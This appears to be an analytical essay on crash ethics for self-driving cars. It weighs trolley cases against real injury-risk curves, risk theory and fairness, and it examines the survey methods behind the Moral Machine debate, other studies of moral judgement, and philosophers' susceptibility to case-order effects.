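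The risks differ because a tyre has only so much grip, and a car that uses some of it to steer has less left for braking. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) estimates from 202 crashes that a pedestrian's risk of death is 10% at an impact speed of 31 mph and 50% at 42 mph. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2024) gives risks from the same curve of 1% at 20 mph, 19% at 35 mph and over 80% at 50 mph. For a person of average age and a vehicle of average height, the curve's formula gives a risk of 5% at about 28 mph. So in the example, the braking car must hit the five at about 28 mph and the swerving car must hit the one at about 42 mph.

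Those speeds are plausible, but the reversal depends on them. Staying is better only if the risk to the one person is more than five times the risk to each of the five. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, the risk reaches 25% at 37 mph, so swerving would be better if the car could slow to below that speed as it swerved. At very high speeds, almost anyone the car hits will die, so swerving is again better, as in the trolley version.

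The answer also depends on the choice of curve. An older American estimate from the AAA Foundation also puts the risk of death at 50% at 42 mph, but reaches 10% at only 23 mph. On that curve, hitting five people at 28 mph would cause more than 0.5 expected deaths, and the car should swerve. Neither estimate settles the tunnel problem, which involves a child, because Monfort and Mueller excluded pedestrians under 16 and the AAA Foundation's figures are averages, while the actual risk varies with age.

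Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, argues more generally that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, however things turn out, given how tyres grip and how little the car will know. This seems right as a default, because a car has better information about what is in its own lane than about what it will meet after a sudden swerve. But "always" is harder to accept, because swerving comes out better on the numbers above when there are five people ahead and the car can slow down almost as well while steering.

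### What the car could have done earlier

A trolley case begins when it is too late to slow down, so it leaves out the car's earlier choices of speed, lane position and following distance. Following distance alone can determine whether a crash is avoidable. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, a car travelling at 45 mph needs 30 metres to stop. If the vehicle in front stops dead in a collision, a one-second gap gives the car only 20 metres, while a two-second gap gives it 40.

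How we judge the Waymo crash in Santa Monica can depend on the point at which the analysis begins. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports that the company compared its car with a model of a fully attentive human driver. The model driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, whereas the car had slowed to under 6 mph. Waymo presented this as evidence of a safety benefit. NHTSA said it would examine whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" near a school.

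Waymo's comparison covers what happened after the child appeared, while the regulator is also concerned with how fast the car approached. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026), the car was within two blocks of the school during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The car could have responded to much of this before it could see the child.

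A rough calculation suggests that approaching one or two miles per hour more slowly might have prevented the collision, assuming the child appeared at the same distance. A car's braking distance rises with the square of its speed. If the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph in the space available, the same braking would have stopped it completely from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. This result would hold even if Waymo's model were entirely accurate.

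Slowing down takes time, and a calculation of expected harm can include the value of that time. Goodall quotes figures that the US Department of Transportation recommended in 2015: $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of a traveller's time. Driving 200 metres at 15 mph instead of 17 mph takes about three and a half seconds longer, which is worth roughly 1.3 cents per passenger. By these figures, slowing down for one passenger is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a death by more than about one in 700 million. The calculation leaves out delays to other traffic and injuries, but the choice of speed arises every time a car passes a school.

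The philosopher Allen Wood has a similar complaint about trolley cases in general. Nyholm (2023) recounts in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that Wood thinks the only real moral issue in many of them is how anyone let the situation arise. Wood cites the novelist Dorothy Allison, who refused to say whether a lone lifeboat should go to five people or to one, and asked instead why there weren't more lifeboats. This goes too far if it means that the final choice doesn't matter, since somebody still has to decide where the lifeboat goes. But the designers of a self-driving car can make such emergencies less likely, because they write the rules for its speed and following distance, as well as its emergency manoeuvres, long before any particular emergency.

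### Fault, right of way and passengers

Most trolley cases also leave out how the people came to be in danger. Nyholm describes Antti Kauppinen's argument that someone who recklessly causes a dangerous situation should bear more of the risk in resolving it than someone who took proper care. Frances Kamm makes almost the same point. The people on the tracks are equally innocent in the trolley cases she and others discuss, but people in traffic may not be. If the five in the example above had run out against a red light while the one was waiting on the pavement, many people would be less willing to swerve. The car's maker may also have a special duty to protect the passengers who trusted it with their safety.

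Keeling accepts that trolley cases omit such features but argues that they are still relevant. If a trolley case shows that it matters whether a car kills someone or lets them die, discovering that fault also matters doesn't make that distinction matter any less. And if a trolley case is a counterexample to the claim that only harm matters, it remains one even if other features matter too.

This is a good defence of trolley cases as tests of principles, but it doesn't show how much each feature matters, or whether it matters as much when other features are present. The number of people saved might matter a great deal when everyone is innocent and much less when the larger group caused the danger. A programmer who took "save the five" from a case where everyone was innocent would need a further argument before applying it to people who had ignored a red light.

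### Is risk different in kind?

Nyholm and Smids make a stronger objection, that reasoning about risk is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes. A harm that might never happen supports different conclusions from one that actually happens. Many people would refuse to kill an innocent pedestrian to save five passengers, but their answer may change if swerving has only a 10% or 1% chance of killing him. Nyholm and Smids suggest that many people would find a 1% risk acceptable. People don't have to make that judgement in a trolley case, because the outcomes are already known.

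Keeling calls this the "Moral Difference Argument" and answers it with the standard model of decisions under risk. The model has four parts:

- a set of possible worlds, such as one in which the pedestrian steps out and one in which she doesn't
- a set of actions, each of which leads to some outcome in each world
- a utility function *u*, which gives the moral value of each outcome
- a credence function *cr*, which gives the car's degree of confidence that each world is the actual one

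On the best-known rule, the car should choose the action with the highest expected utility:

*cr*(*w*₁)*u*(*x*₁) + *cr*(*w*₂)*u*(*x*₂) + … + *cr*(*w*ₙ)*u*(*x*ₙ)

Here *x*₁ is the outcome of the action in world *w*₁, and so on. Keeling argues that trolley cases help people work out *u* because they show which features make an outcome better or worse, while *cr* accounts for risk. People need to know what utility is before they can calculate expected utility, so the work on trolley cases remains useful when outcomes are uncertain.

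The reversal example is compatible with this view. Suppose someone thinks it is worse to swerve into a bystander than to hit people already in the car's path, and counts the bystander's death as *k* deaths, where *k* is more than 1. If she would still swerve in the trolley version, *k* must be less than 5. In the road version, staying counts as 0.25 expected deaths and swerving as 0.5*k*, so she should stay if *k* is more than 0.5. Anyone whose *k* is between 1 and 5 will therefore swerve in the trolley version and stay in the road version, even though she uses the same *k* in both.

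Keeling's model can also explain Nyholm and Smids's pedestrian case. Suppose the five passengers will certainly die unless the car swerves, and someone sets *k* at 10. She will refuse to swerve if doing so is certain to kill the pedestrian, because 10 is more than 5. If the risk to the pedestrian is 10%, the weight against swerving falls to 1, and at 1% it falls to 0.1, so the same reasoning leads her to swerve in both cases.

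The model works less well for someone who thinks that killing an innocent person is forbidden whatever the benefits. No finite *k* represents that view, and if *k* is infinite, even a one-in-a-billion risk of killing someone outweighs any benefit, so the car can never be driven. To allow driving, she has to choose the probability at which the prohibition begins, and a case in which every death is certain can't help her choose it.

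### Small risks spread over many people

Keeling's reply also assumes that the value of a harm stays the same when it becomes a small risk to many people. An action that will certainly kill one known person has one expected death, and so does an action that gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. If *u* only counts deaths, expected utility treats the two actions as equally bad.

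Few people treat them that way. Goodall notes that the government's $9.4 million figure is for preventing deaths among people nobody can yet identify. It doesn't allow anyone to pay that amount and kill a particular person, and rescuers don't consult it when miners are trapped underground. He suggests that risk management should give a life more weight as death becomes more likely, so that the value of preventing it rises faster than its probability.

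His suggestion fits these reactions but works badly for a fleet of cars. Suppose the weight is the square of the probability, so that a certain death counts as 1 and a one-in-a-million risk of death counts as one-trillionth. A million such risks then count as only one-millionth of a certain death, although one person is still likely to die. Software repeats the same manoeuvre so often that tiny risks add up to a fairly predictable number of deaths, which this formula would almost ignore. A better reading of the miners' case may be that people owe something extra to a person in immediate danger, even though the deaths of unidentified people matter just as much.

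Exposing someone to a risk can be wrong even if nobody is harmed. 4brad's *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences* points out that the law punishes speeding drivers who hit nobody, while a careful driver who kills someone by accident may face no criminal penalty. Keeling could include this in his model, since he defines outcomes broadly enough to cover what kind of action someone performed. The fact that a driver exposed a child to danger without good reason could then lower the utility of an outcome in which the child is unharmed. But in a trolley case each person is certain either to die or to survive, so the case can't show how bad it is to expose someone to a risk. For this part of *u*, Nyholm and Smids are right that people need to think about risk directly.

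How the risk is shared also matters, because a car can reduce expected harm overall while making some people bear more of it. Goodall describes another Google patent in which a car drives in the middle lane between a large truck and a small car. To reduce the total danger, it moves a little towards the small car, because colliding with the truck would be worse. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without either group having been asked. Goodall raises a similar worry about cars that leave more room behind heavy vehicles, since the extra crashes could fall on people who can only afford small, cheap cars.

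In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue that ethicists and engineers have both missed this problem. Ethicists who discuss unavoidable crashes set the probability of a collision to one and consider only its severity, whereas engineers concentrate on making collisions less likely. Every position a car takes between two other vehicles affects both the probability and the severity of a collision. Krügel and Uhl draw on the risk philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea that imposing a risk may be acceptable if there is a consensus behind it. People in their own survey were more altruistic than those in earlier studies in which deaths were certain, which suggests that such a consensus can't be inferred from answers to trolley cases. Even a real consensus might not be fair to a minority who bear most of the risk, so the people in small cars would still need a justification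 that they could reasonably accept.

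## What surveys based on trolley cases measure

Most of the evidence about what people want self-driving cars to do comes from surveys that use crash dilemmas. These surveys record stated preferences, or what people say they would choose in a hypothetical case rather than what they do. Answers can change completely depending on the options offered, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows the question.

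### How the Moral Machine worked

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab put the Moral Machine online in June 2016 and called it a "serious game". Anyone could use the website, and the researchers didn't draw a sample. After each session, the site showed users how their choices compared with other people's and let them share the result with friends. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*.

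The site showed users two pictures of the same emergency and asked them to click on the one that showed what the car should do. In one example, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. This format is a forced choice, which means that users had only two options and could not decline to choose or treat the two groups alike.

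Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 came in pairs, each focused on one of six factors: the characters' sex, age, fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and number. The software varied three more factors at random: whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each side had one to five characters drawn from a cast of 20, which made about 26 million dilemmas possible.

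Because the factors varied at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately, using a method called conjoint analysis. For age, they compared how often users spared young characters with how often they spared old ones, averaging over everything else in the pictures:

effect of age = P(spared if young) − P(spared if old) = 0.49

When young characters face old ones, one group always survives, so their probabilities of being spared add up to 1. Those probabilities must be about 0.745 for the young and 0.255 for the old, meaning users spared the young roughly three times out of four.

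This average doesn't show how many people think age should matter. It could arise if every user spared the young about three times out of four, or if 49% always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age, because people who ignore age still spare the young half the time (0.49 + 0.51 ÷ 2 = 0.745). A forced choice can therefore show a large effect even when most people don't want age to count.

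The other two strong preferences were for sparing people over pets and more lives over fewer. Users also favoured people who were crossing legally, people of higher status, fitter people and women. They had weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course. Users in a cluster of mainly East Asian and Islamic countries favoured the young much less than users elsewhere did, and users in countries with more economic inequality gave more weight to status.

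Awad and colleagues see such patterns as support for the study's external validity, the degree to which its results hold outside the study. The patterns show that people weren't clicking at random, but someone who spared an executive rather than a homeless man may still not want cars to make that choice.

The users weren't typical of their countries. Of those who gave details about themselves, only 27% were women, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the population by sex, age, income and education. The effects kept their direction and order, except for the small preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. But reweighting can't correct for whatever made these people want to play, such as an interest in technology. The researchers warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive.

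"The Moral Machine Experiment" acknowledges that users knew for certain who the characters were and who would die. It calls these assumptions "technologically unrealistic" but necessary to keep the project manageable. We therefore can't infer from the answers what the same users would choose if staying on course carried a 5% risk of death.

### When equal treatment is an option

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that a forced choice can hardly detect a preference for equality. They distinguished personal features, such as age, sex and status, from structural features, such as how many people are at risk and whether the car must swerve. For their main study they recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, roughly matching each country's population by age, sex and ethnic group, and analysed the answers of the 2,352 who passed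 all the attention checks.

Each person answered eight questions about how to program self-driving cars, each about a single feature. The options people saw varied at random. Some, for instance, had to choose between killing men to save women and killing women to save men, and 87.7% of them saved women. Others could also choose to have the car treat men and women equally, and 97.9% of them did.

Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, nearly everyone in the 87.7% would probably have chosen equal treatment if it had been offered. The forced choice measured how people choose between victims they would rather treat equally. It makes a slight preference look like a strong one, because someone who barely cares about the victims' sex gives the same answer as someone who cares a great deal. In the Moral Machine, where respondents weighed sex against other features, the preference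 for women was weak.

About 80% of those who could choose equal treatment also wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about the number of lives, where people preferred to save more.

People might have liked the equal option only because it didn't mention killing, so Bigman and Gray reworded it in a second study, with 843 Americans from an online panel. The new version said the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). For lawfulness, however, 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who were obeying the law over people who were breaking it.

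A third study asked 993 Americans which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only structural features, while the other also considered personal features such as age, sex and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car. This shows that few people want cars to consider all of these personal features, but not that they reject every one. Someone who wanted cars to favour children, but not the rich, had to choose between a car that considered both age and status and one that considered neither.

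Bigman and Gray also imagine a version of the Moral Machine in which people must choose between black and white victims. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. Bigman and Gray think the same caution should apply to the features the Moral Machine did include.

### The reply from the Moral Machine's researchers

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accepted that how preferences are measured can affect the result, but argued that Bigman and Gray's method has its own biases. In Bigman and Gray's main study, the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not the third. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues suggested that the third option could, just as accurately, have said that the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They noted that in the second study, which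 used less flattering wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

The wording may not explain the whole drop, because the participants changed too. The main study used balanced samples from two countries, and the second used an American online panel. Support for treating men and women equally fell only from 97.9% to 92.6%. The reply is a stronger challenge on lawfulness, where the majority view reversed.

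Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine itself. After their 13 dilemmas, users could open a page with nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and anyone who wanted equal treatment could leave it in the middle or move it there. The software set the starting positions by estimating each user's preferences from their earlier choices. More than 99% of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the researchers answers from 585,531 users.

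The slider answers confirmed users' strong preferences for people over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old and pedestrians who cross legally over those who don't. On sex, fitness, staying on course and protecting pedestrians over passengers, users most often chose equality, which fits the weak effects of these factors in the dilemmas. Social status was the exception, because users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas revealed an implicit bias that users would be unhappy to see cars act on.

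Users could express a preference for equality with the sliders, contrary to the complaint that they never could, but the sliders aren't a neutral test. A user whose age slider began near the baby had to move it to reach the middle, and people often adjust too little from a starting point. The middle also had no label, so the option of treating people equally was less obvious than in Bigman and Gray's survey. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they checked only users who had moved a given slider, but those users had also seen a starting point.

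In their reply, Awad and colleagues also point out that users who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it in the dilemmas. If 80% had done so, the effect of age would have been at most 0.20, even if everyone else had always spared the young. The measured effect was 0.49. Either the Moral Machine's users cared more about age than Bigman and Gray's participants, or many people who favour equality as a rule still save the child when they see the two pictures. Awad and colleagues allow for something like the second explanation when they say that the two methods may bring out different sides of preferences that people haven't yet settled.

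| Preference | Moral Machine dilemmas | Moral Machine sliders | Bigman and Gray, with an equal option |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lives | Strong | Strong | Saving more was the most common answer |
| The young | Strong | Strong | About 80% chose equality |
| People crossing legally | Moderate | Strong | Equality was most common in the main study; 53.1% favoured the law-abiding in the second |
| Women | Weak | Equality was most common | 97.9% chose equality |
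| Fitter people | Weak | Equality was most common | Equality was most common |
| High status | Clear | Equality was most common | Equality was most common |

Both sides' data show that most people don't want cars to discriminate by sex, fitness or status when the survey lets them say so. Bigman and Gray were right that forced choices gave a misleading impression of people's views on these features. Awad and colleagues were right that the wording of the equal option matters, and they have good evidence that many of their users wanted cars to favour the young. It is still unclear whether the wider public wants this. Even if most people do, that may not be a good enough reason to program it.

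### Three kinds of realism

All these answers came from people looking at a screen, with no car and no victim. Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022), in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, recount an influential criticism by Bauman and colleagues, who argued that trolley cases lack three kinds of realism:

- experimental realism, which a study has if participants find the situation engaging and take it seriously
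- mundane realism, which it has if the situation resembles everyday life
- psychological realism, which it has if the situation sets off the same mental processes as a real one

A study can have one of these kinds of realism without the others. A tunnel problem in virtual reality may be frightening, which gives it more experimental realism, but it is still unlike anything that happens to most people on the way to work. A choice about following distance is familiar but may not feel like a moral choice. Psychological realism matters most for predicting how people will react to real crashes, and it is the hardest to check because someone has to compare the study with real crashes.

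### Time pressure, viewpoint and "no preference"

Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, tried to make the dilemmas more realistic in several ways at once. They showed 406 people eight dilemmas each, in less cartoonish drawings. People could choose to have the car continue into the pedestrians, choose to have it swerve and endanger its passengers, or answer "no preference". Some saw the scene as a passenger would, some as a pedestrian and some as an observer. About half had only 15 seconds for each answer.

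Participants chose swerving in 62.5% of answers, continuing in 18.6% and "no preference" in 18.9%. A forced choice would have recorded the "no preference" answers as support for swerving or continuing. The "no preference" share is far below the majorities for equality in Bigman and Gray's survey, but the two answers mean different things. People who chose "no preference" may have been indifferent, unsure or unwilling to choose, whereas those who chose equal treatment were choosing a rule for the car to follow. Tolmeijer and colleagues also varied only the number of people and the colour of the traffic light, so participants had no age or sex to disregard.

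People with 15 seconds to answer chose to swerve in 64% of their answers, compared with 61% for people with unlimited time. The evidence for this difference is weak (*p* = 0.047), and the calculation appears to treat each person's eight answers as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, found a much larger effect with a shorter time limit. In their first experiment, a car had to kill either one pedestrian or its one passenger. Of the people with five seconds to decide, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those with 30 seconds. Frank and colleagues removed everyone who answered too slowly under the short limit or too quickly under the long one, about a quarter of the sample. They were therefore partly comparing quick people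 with slow people, which may explain some of the difference.

Tolmeijer and colleagues attribute their result to an instinct to swerve around anything on the road. Another experiment by Frank and colleagues counts against this. They reversed the car's path, so that staying on course would kill the passenger and swerving would kill the pedestrian, and participants' choices changed little. Participants seem to have been sparing the pedestrian, whichever way the car had to go.

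Tolmeijer and colleagues found that viewpoint made no difference, but Frank and colleagues found that it did. In Frank and colleagues' first experiment, 32.4% of people who imagined being the passenger sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 22.8% of those who imagined being the pedestrian. The effect was about as large in their next three experiments. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that still pictures may be too weak to produce the viewpoint effect that an earlier team had found in virtual reality. But Frank and colleagues used still pictures too, so that can't be the whole explanation.

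### Braking and graded risk

Most crash dilemmas leave out the option people may want most, which is for the car to brake in its lane. In 2019 Meder and colleagues published a study of how people choose when they know the probabilities and when they don't. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, the participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, even when this wasn't the action with the best overall result. Swerving was more popular when the probabilities were unknown. Tolmeijer and colleagues deliberately made an emergency stop impossible in their dilemmas, so their 62.5% for swerving reflects what people choose when braking can't help and doesn't contradict Meder and colleagues.

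Other researchers have kept the choice between victims but made the harm less certain. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked people to program their own car to save either five pedestrians or the driver. In four experiments, most participants saved the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury was an important influence on their choice.

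Krügel and Uhl removed the emergency altogether. They asked people in Germany to position a self-driving car travelling between two other road users, adjusting it in 99 small steps. Moving the car closer to either one made a collision with that one more likely, and the middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a crash. A crash was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved.

On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more people inside. They would have left it in the middle if they had cared only about avoiding crashes. The shift was modest, at about two steps for each increase of one in the ratio of passengers. A car between five people and one would therefore be eight or nine steps further from the five than a car between two equal groups. People who imagined themselves inside the self-driving car chose much the same positions as people who imagined it empty,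 although moving off centre raised their own risk. People left slightly more room for cyclists than for drivers, even though a crash would have been equally fatal for both.

This format is much closer to everyday driving than a tunnel problem, since every car on a busy road has to choose a position. It is also harder to understand. Of the 4,104 people who began the survey, only 1,807 answered both comprehension questions correctly and stayed in the study. Krügel and Uhl started with a representative sample, but the people who passed may differ from those who failed. Also, someone who accepts a slightly higher risk by pressing an arrow key might not buy a car that drives that way.

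### Virtual reality and video

Virtual reality can make a crash dilemma more engaging, but it doesn't necessarily change the options. Sütfeld and colleagues (2017) had people steer a simulated car on a two-lane road with a different obstacle in each lane. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, describe the results as consistent with the Moral Machine's. Drivers tended to spare people rather than animals, larger groups rather than individuals, and the young rather than the old. But a driver who thinks age shouldn't count still has to hit someone, and one steering movement doesn't reveal her reason. Bigman and Gray's objection therefore also applies to the simulator.

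The evidence on whether immersion changes moral choices is mixed. Carron and colleagues report that when Navarrete and colleagues put the original trolley case into virtual reality, 90% of participants diverted the trolley, much as people do in written surveys. Several later teams found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person for several in virtual reality than on paper. This might be because the scene feels more real, because it feels like a game, or because pressing a switch is a different mental task from judging whether someone should press it. Cecchini and colleagues cite a comparison of traffic dilemmas presented in text, desktop video and immersive virtual reality, which found no significant difference.

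Their own experiments used ordinary driving instead of dilemmas. In one story, a parent rushing a child to school comes to a yellow light. The researchers varied three things: the agent (a caring or an abusive parent), the deed (stopping or speeding up to beat the red light) and the consequence (arriving on time or having a minor collision). In the first experiment, 457 professional ethicists read the stories or watched them as video clips, then rated what the driver did from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher the average rating was when each element was good rather than bad.

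| What varied | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: good or bad character | 1.06 | 3.72 |
| Deed: obeying or breaking the rule | −1.37 | 1.66 |
| Consequence: no collision or a collision | 1.97 | 0.13 |

Switching between text and video changed every effect and reversed one. Readers rated drivers who broke the rule more highly than drivers who obeyed it, while viewers did the opposite. Consequences affected ratings a good deal in the text and hardly at all in the video. Cecchini and colleagues have no firm explanation for the reversal, which did not appear in an earlier study with similar ethicists and the same written stories.

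In a second experiment, 146 students watched clips on a 360-degree screen. All three elements had the expected effect, and the driver's character again had the largest. The video is closer to what a bystander sees, but the clips opened with striking scenes of cruelty, which may have drawn attention away from the driving, and a bystander rarely knows whether a driver is kind to animals. The drivers were also human. A self-driving car has no character in that sense, although Cecchini and colleagues suggest that people may read aggression or courtesy into the way it accelerates and brakes.

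### Hypothetical and real choices

Researchers cannot ethically stage a real crash dilemma, so the closest evidence comes from smaller harms. Bostyn and colleagues asked people to decide whether to give one mouse a very painful electric shock to spare five others. Carron and colleagues report that 84% of the people who faced this as a real decision chose to shock the one mouse. When the decision was hypothetical, 66% predicted that they would.

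Most people chose to sacrifice one for several in both versions, but the hypothetical answers overstated how many would refuse: 34% refused on paper and 16% when the decision was real. One might have expected more people to refuse when they had to act. It is not known whether the same gap exists for human lives. Self-driving cars add a further difference, since the public will mostly be judging what software does rather than acting themselves.

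Such gaps may arise partly because people don't fully believe what a dilemma tells them. Carron and colleagues found that people were more willing to sacrifice one patient for several when the action was plausible, but setting the medical dilemma in the Covid-19 pandemic made no difference to their answers. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* (Carron, Brigaud and colleagues, 2024) compared full stories with bare questions in a later experiment with 334 students. Students who read the stories were more willing to make the sacrifice themselves, partly because it seemed more plausible, but they were no more likely to judge it appropriate.

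Crash dilemmas can have the same problem. Researchers may tell respondents that hitting a barrier will kill the passenger, but respondents know that passengers have seat belts and airbags and pedestrians don't. A respondent who chooses the barrier may hope that everyone will live. The researchers would then record a judgement about risk as a preference for pedestrians over passengers. Few researchers ask respondents whether they believed the stated outcomes, though it would be easy to do.

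### Why study a technology before it exists?

When Awad and colleagues built the Moral Machine, hardly anyone could buy or ride in a driverless car. They argued in their reply to Bigman and Gray that anyone who wants to settle the ethics of such cars before they reach the market can only collect stated preferences. Waiting for better data would mean waiting until companies had already made the decisions. In *The science fiction science method* (2025), three members of the team, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, later defended research on technologies that don't yet exist.

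In an earlier version of the Moral Machine paper, Awad and colleagues also accepted that people's preferences may change once self-driving cars have killed identifiable victims. They argued that nobody will be able to understand the change without an earlier baseline. This is a good reason to have asked early, but a baseline is useful only if someone later puts the same questions to comparable people. A website open to anyone curious can't guarantee that. If users in 2030 cared less about age than users in 2017 did, the public's views might have changed, or different kinds of people might have visited the site. It would be easier to recruit people comparable to those in Bigman and Gray's samples.

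The argument that researchers have to rely on hypothetical cases has also weakened since 2018. Robotaxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so researchers can observe who rides again, what riders complain about and how pedestrians respond to a car that waits or pushes ahead. These observations don't show whom people would want a car to hit. Hypothetical cases are still the only source for that, but researchers can at least vary the format to find out which answers depend on it.

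### Findings that hold across formats

The preference for saving more lives is the most robust. It appears in forced choices, in slider responses, in the driving simulator and in Bigman and Gray's survey, where people could have chosen equality instead. It also appears in Krügel and Uhl's traffic scenes, where nobody was certain to die. In Tolmeijer and colleagues' dilemmas, when the car had a red light, people chose to swerve in 81% of answers if pedestrians outnumbered passengers and in 59% if there were fewer pedestrians than passengers. The preference has a limit, since many people in Meder and colleagues' study would rather have the car brake in its lane than seek the best total outcome.

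Survey participants also fairly consistently support protecting people who obey traffic rules. When there were equal numbers of pedestrians and passengers, Tolmeijer and colleagues' participants wanted the car to swerve in 68% of answers if it had a red light and in 57% if it had a green one. Tolmeijer and colleagues name this preference and the one for saving more people as the few results that generalise across surveys. Support for protecting people who obey the rules is less secure than support for saving more people, because a majority in Bigman and Gray's main study preferred to ignore lawfulness, although a narrow majority in their second study did not.

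People preferred to save the young both when clicking on pictures and when steering in virtual reality, but not when they had a clearly labelled option to treat people equally. A direct test would show everyone the same Moral Machine pictures and offer a random half a third answer, that the car should ignore age. Researchers could word that answer with and without the word "kill". If most people offered the third answer still saved the child, the evidence for Awad and colleagues' reading would be much stronger. If most chose to ignore age, the 0.49 for sparing the young would look more like the 87.7% who saved women.

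## Whose judgement about trolley cases should count

Suppose a careful survey found that most people want cars to favour children, even when the survey offered equal treatment as an option. A regulator would still have to decide whether to follow the majority. Philosophers might object that the majority had overlooked a good argument, and engineers might object that no car will ever need such a rule. The public, philosophers and engineers all have some claim to be heard, but on different questions.

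### Does training make moral judgement more reliable?

According to the expertise defence, philosophers have spent years comparing cases such as the switch and the footbridge, so they should notice when an irrelevant detail is swaying them. The defence is a reply to experiments in which ordinary people's verdicts changed with such details, including the order in which they read the cases.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they tested for the effect again under conditions more favourable to expertise. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant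 read two cases about a runaway boxcar, in random order. One was Switch, a version of Thomson's switch case. The other was either Push, a version of her footbridge case in which the victim is a hiker, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

| Result | Switch came first | Switch came second |
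|---|---|---|
| Average rating of Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Rated Push and Switch the same | 24% | 45% |
| Rated Drop and Switch the same | 46% | 70% |
| Ethics specialists who rated their two cases the same | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers who rated their two cases the same | 42% | 52% |

People who had just condemned pushing the hiker judged flipping the switch more harshly. Ratings changed by 0.62 standard deviations for Switch, 0.31 for Drop and 0.18 for Push. Philosophers were not significantly steadier than the other academics, although the study was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference in the ratings. The ethics specialists appear less steady than their colleagues in the table, but there were only 99 of them and that difference wasn't significant either.

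Half the participants were told to consider both sides and imagine other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order of the cases swayed them about as much. Whether philosophers already knew the cases, called themselves experts on them or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand also made no clear difference.

Wording also affected participants' choices. They chose between saving some of the people in danger for certain and taking a gamble that would save either all of them or none. Among philosophers, 79% gambled when the options were stated in terms of deaths, and 32% when the same options were stated in terms of lives saved. A carmaker that consulted a philosopher about two crash dilemmas might get different advice depending on which one it described first.

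### Replies on behalf of philosophers

Many philosophers may have stable judgements despite these averages. When the share of people who treat Push and Switch alike rises from 24% to 45%, at least 21 people in every 100 would have answered differently in the other order, but the remaining 79 may have answered the same either way. The stable ones are hard to identify, because neither specialising in ethics nor claiming a stable opinion distinguished them from the rest.

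The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that it can be reasonable to answer a case differently after seeing another one, because the earlier case may teach you something. A newcomer who reads Push may realise that the man on the side track has as much right to live as the hiker. This explanation is less plausible for someone who has taught both cases for years.

Regina Rini, another philosopher, finds it odd that experts showed an order effect, since they could have remembered their usual answers. Perhaps those who changed had never settled on an answer, which would matter little if they don't rely on such verdicts in their work. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about stable opinions partly to test this idea. Rini replied that people may be reluctant to call their professional opinions unstable, and suggested studying philosophers who use a particular verdict as evidence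 and think it reliable. If order changed those verdicts too, the expertise defence would be seriously weakened.

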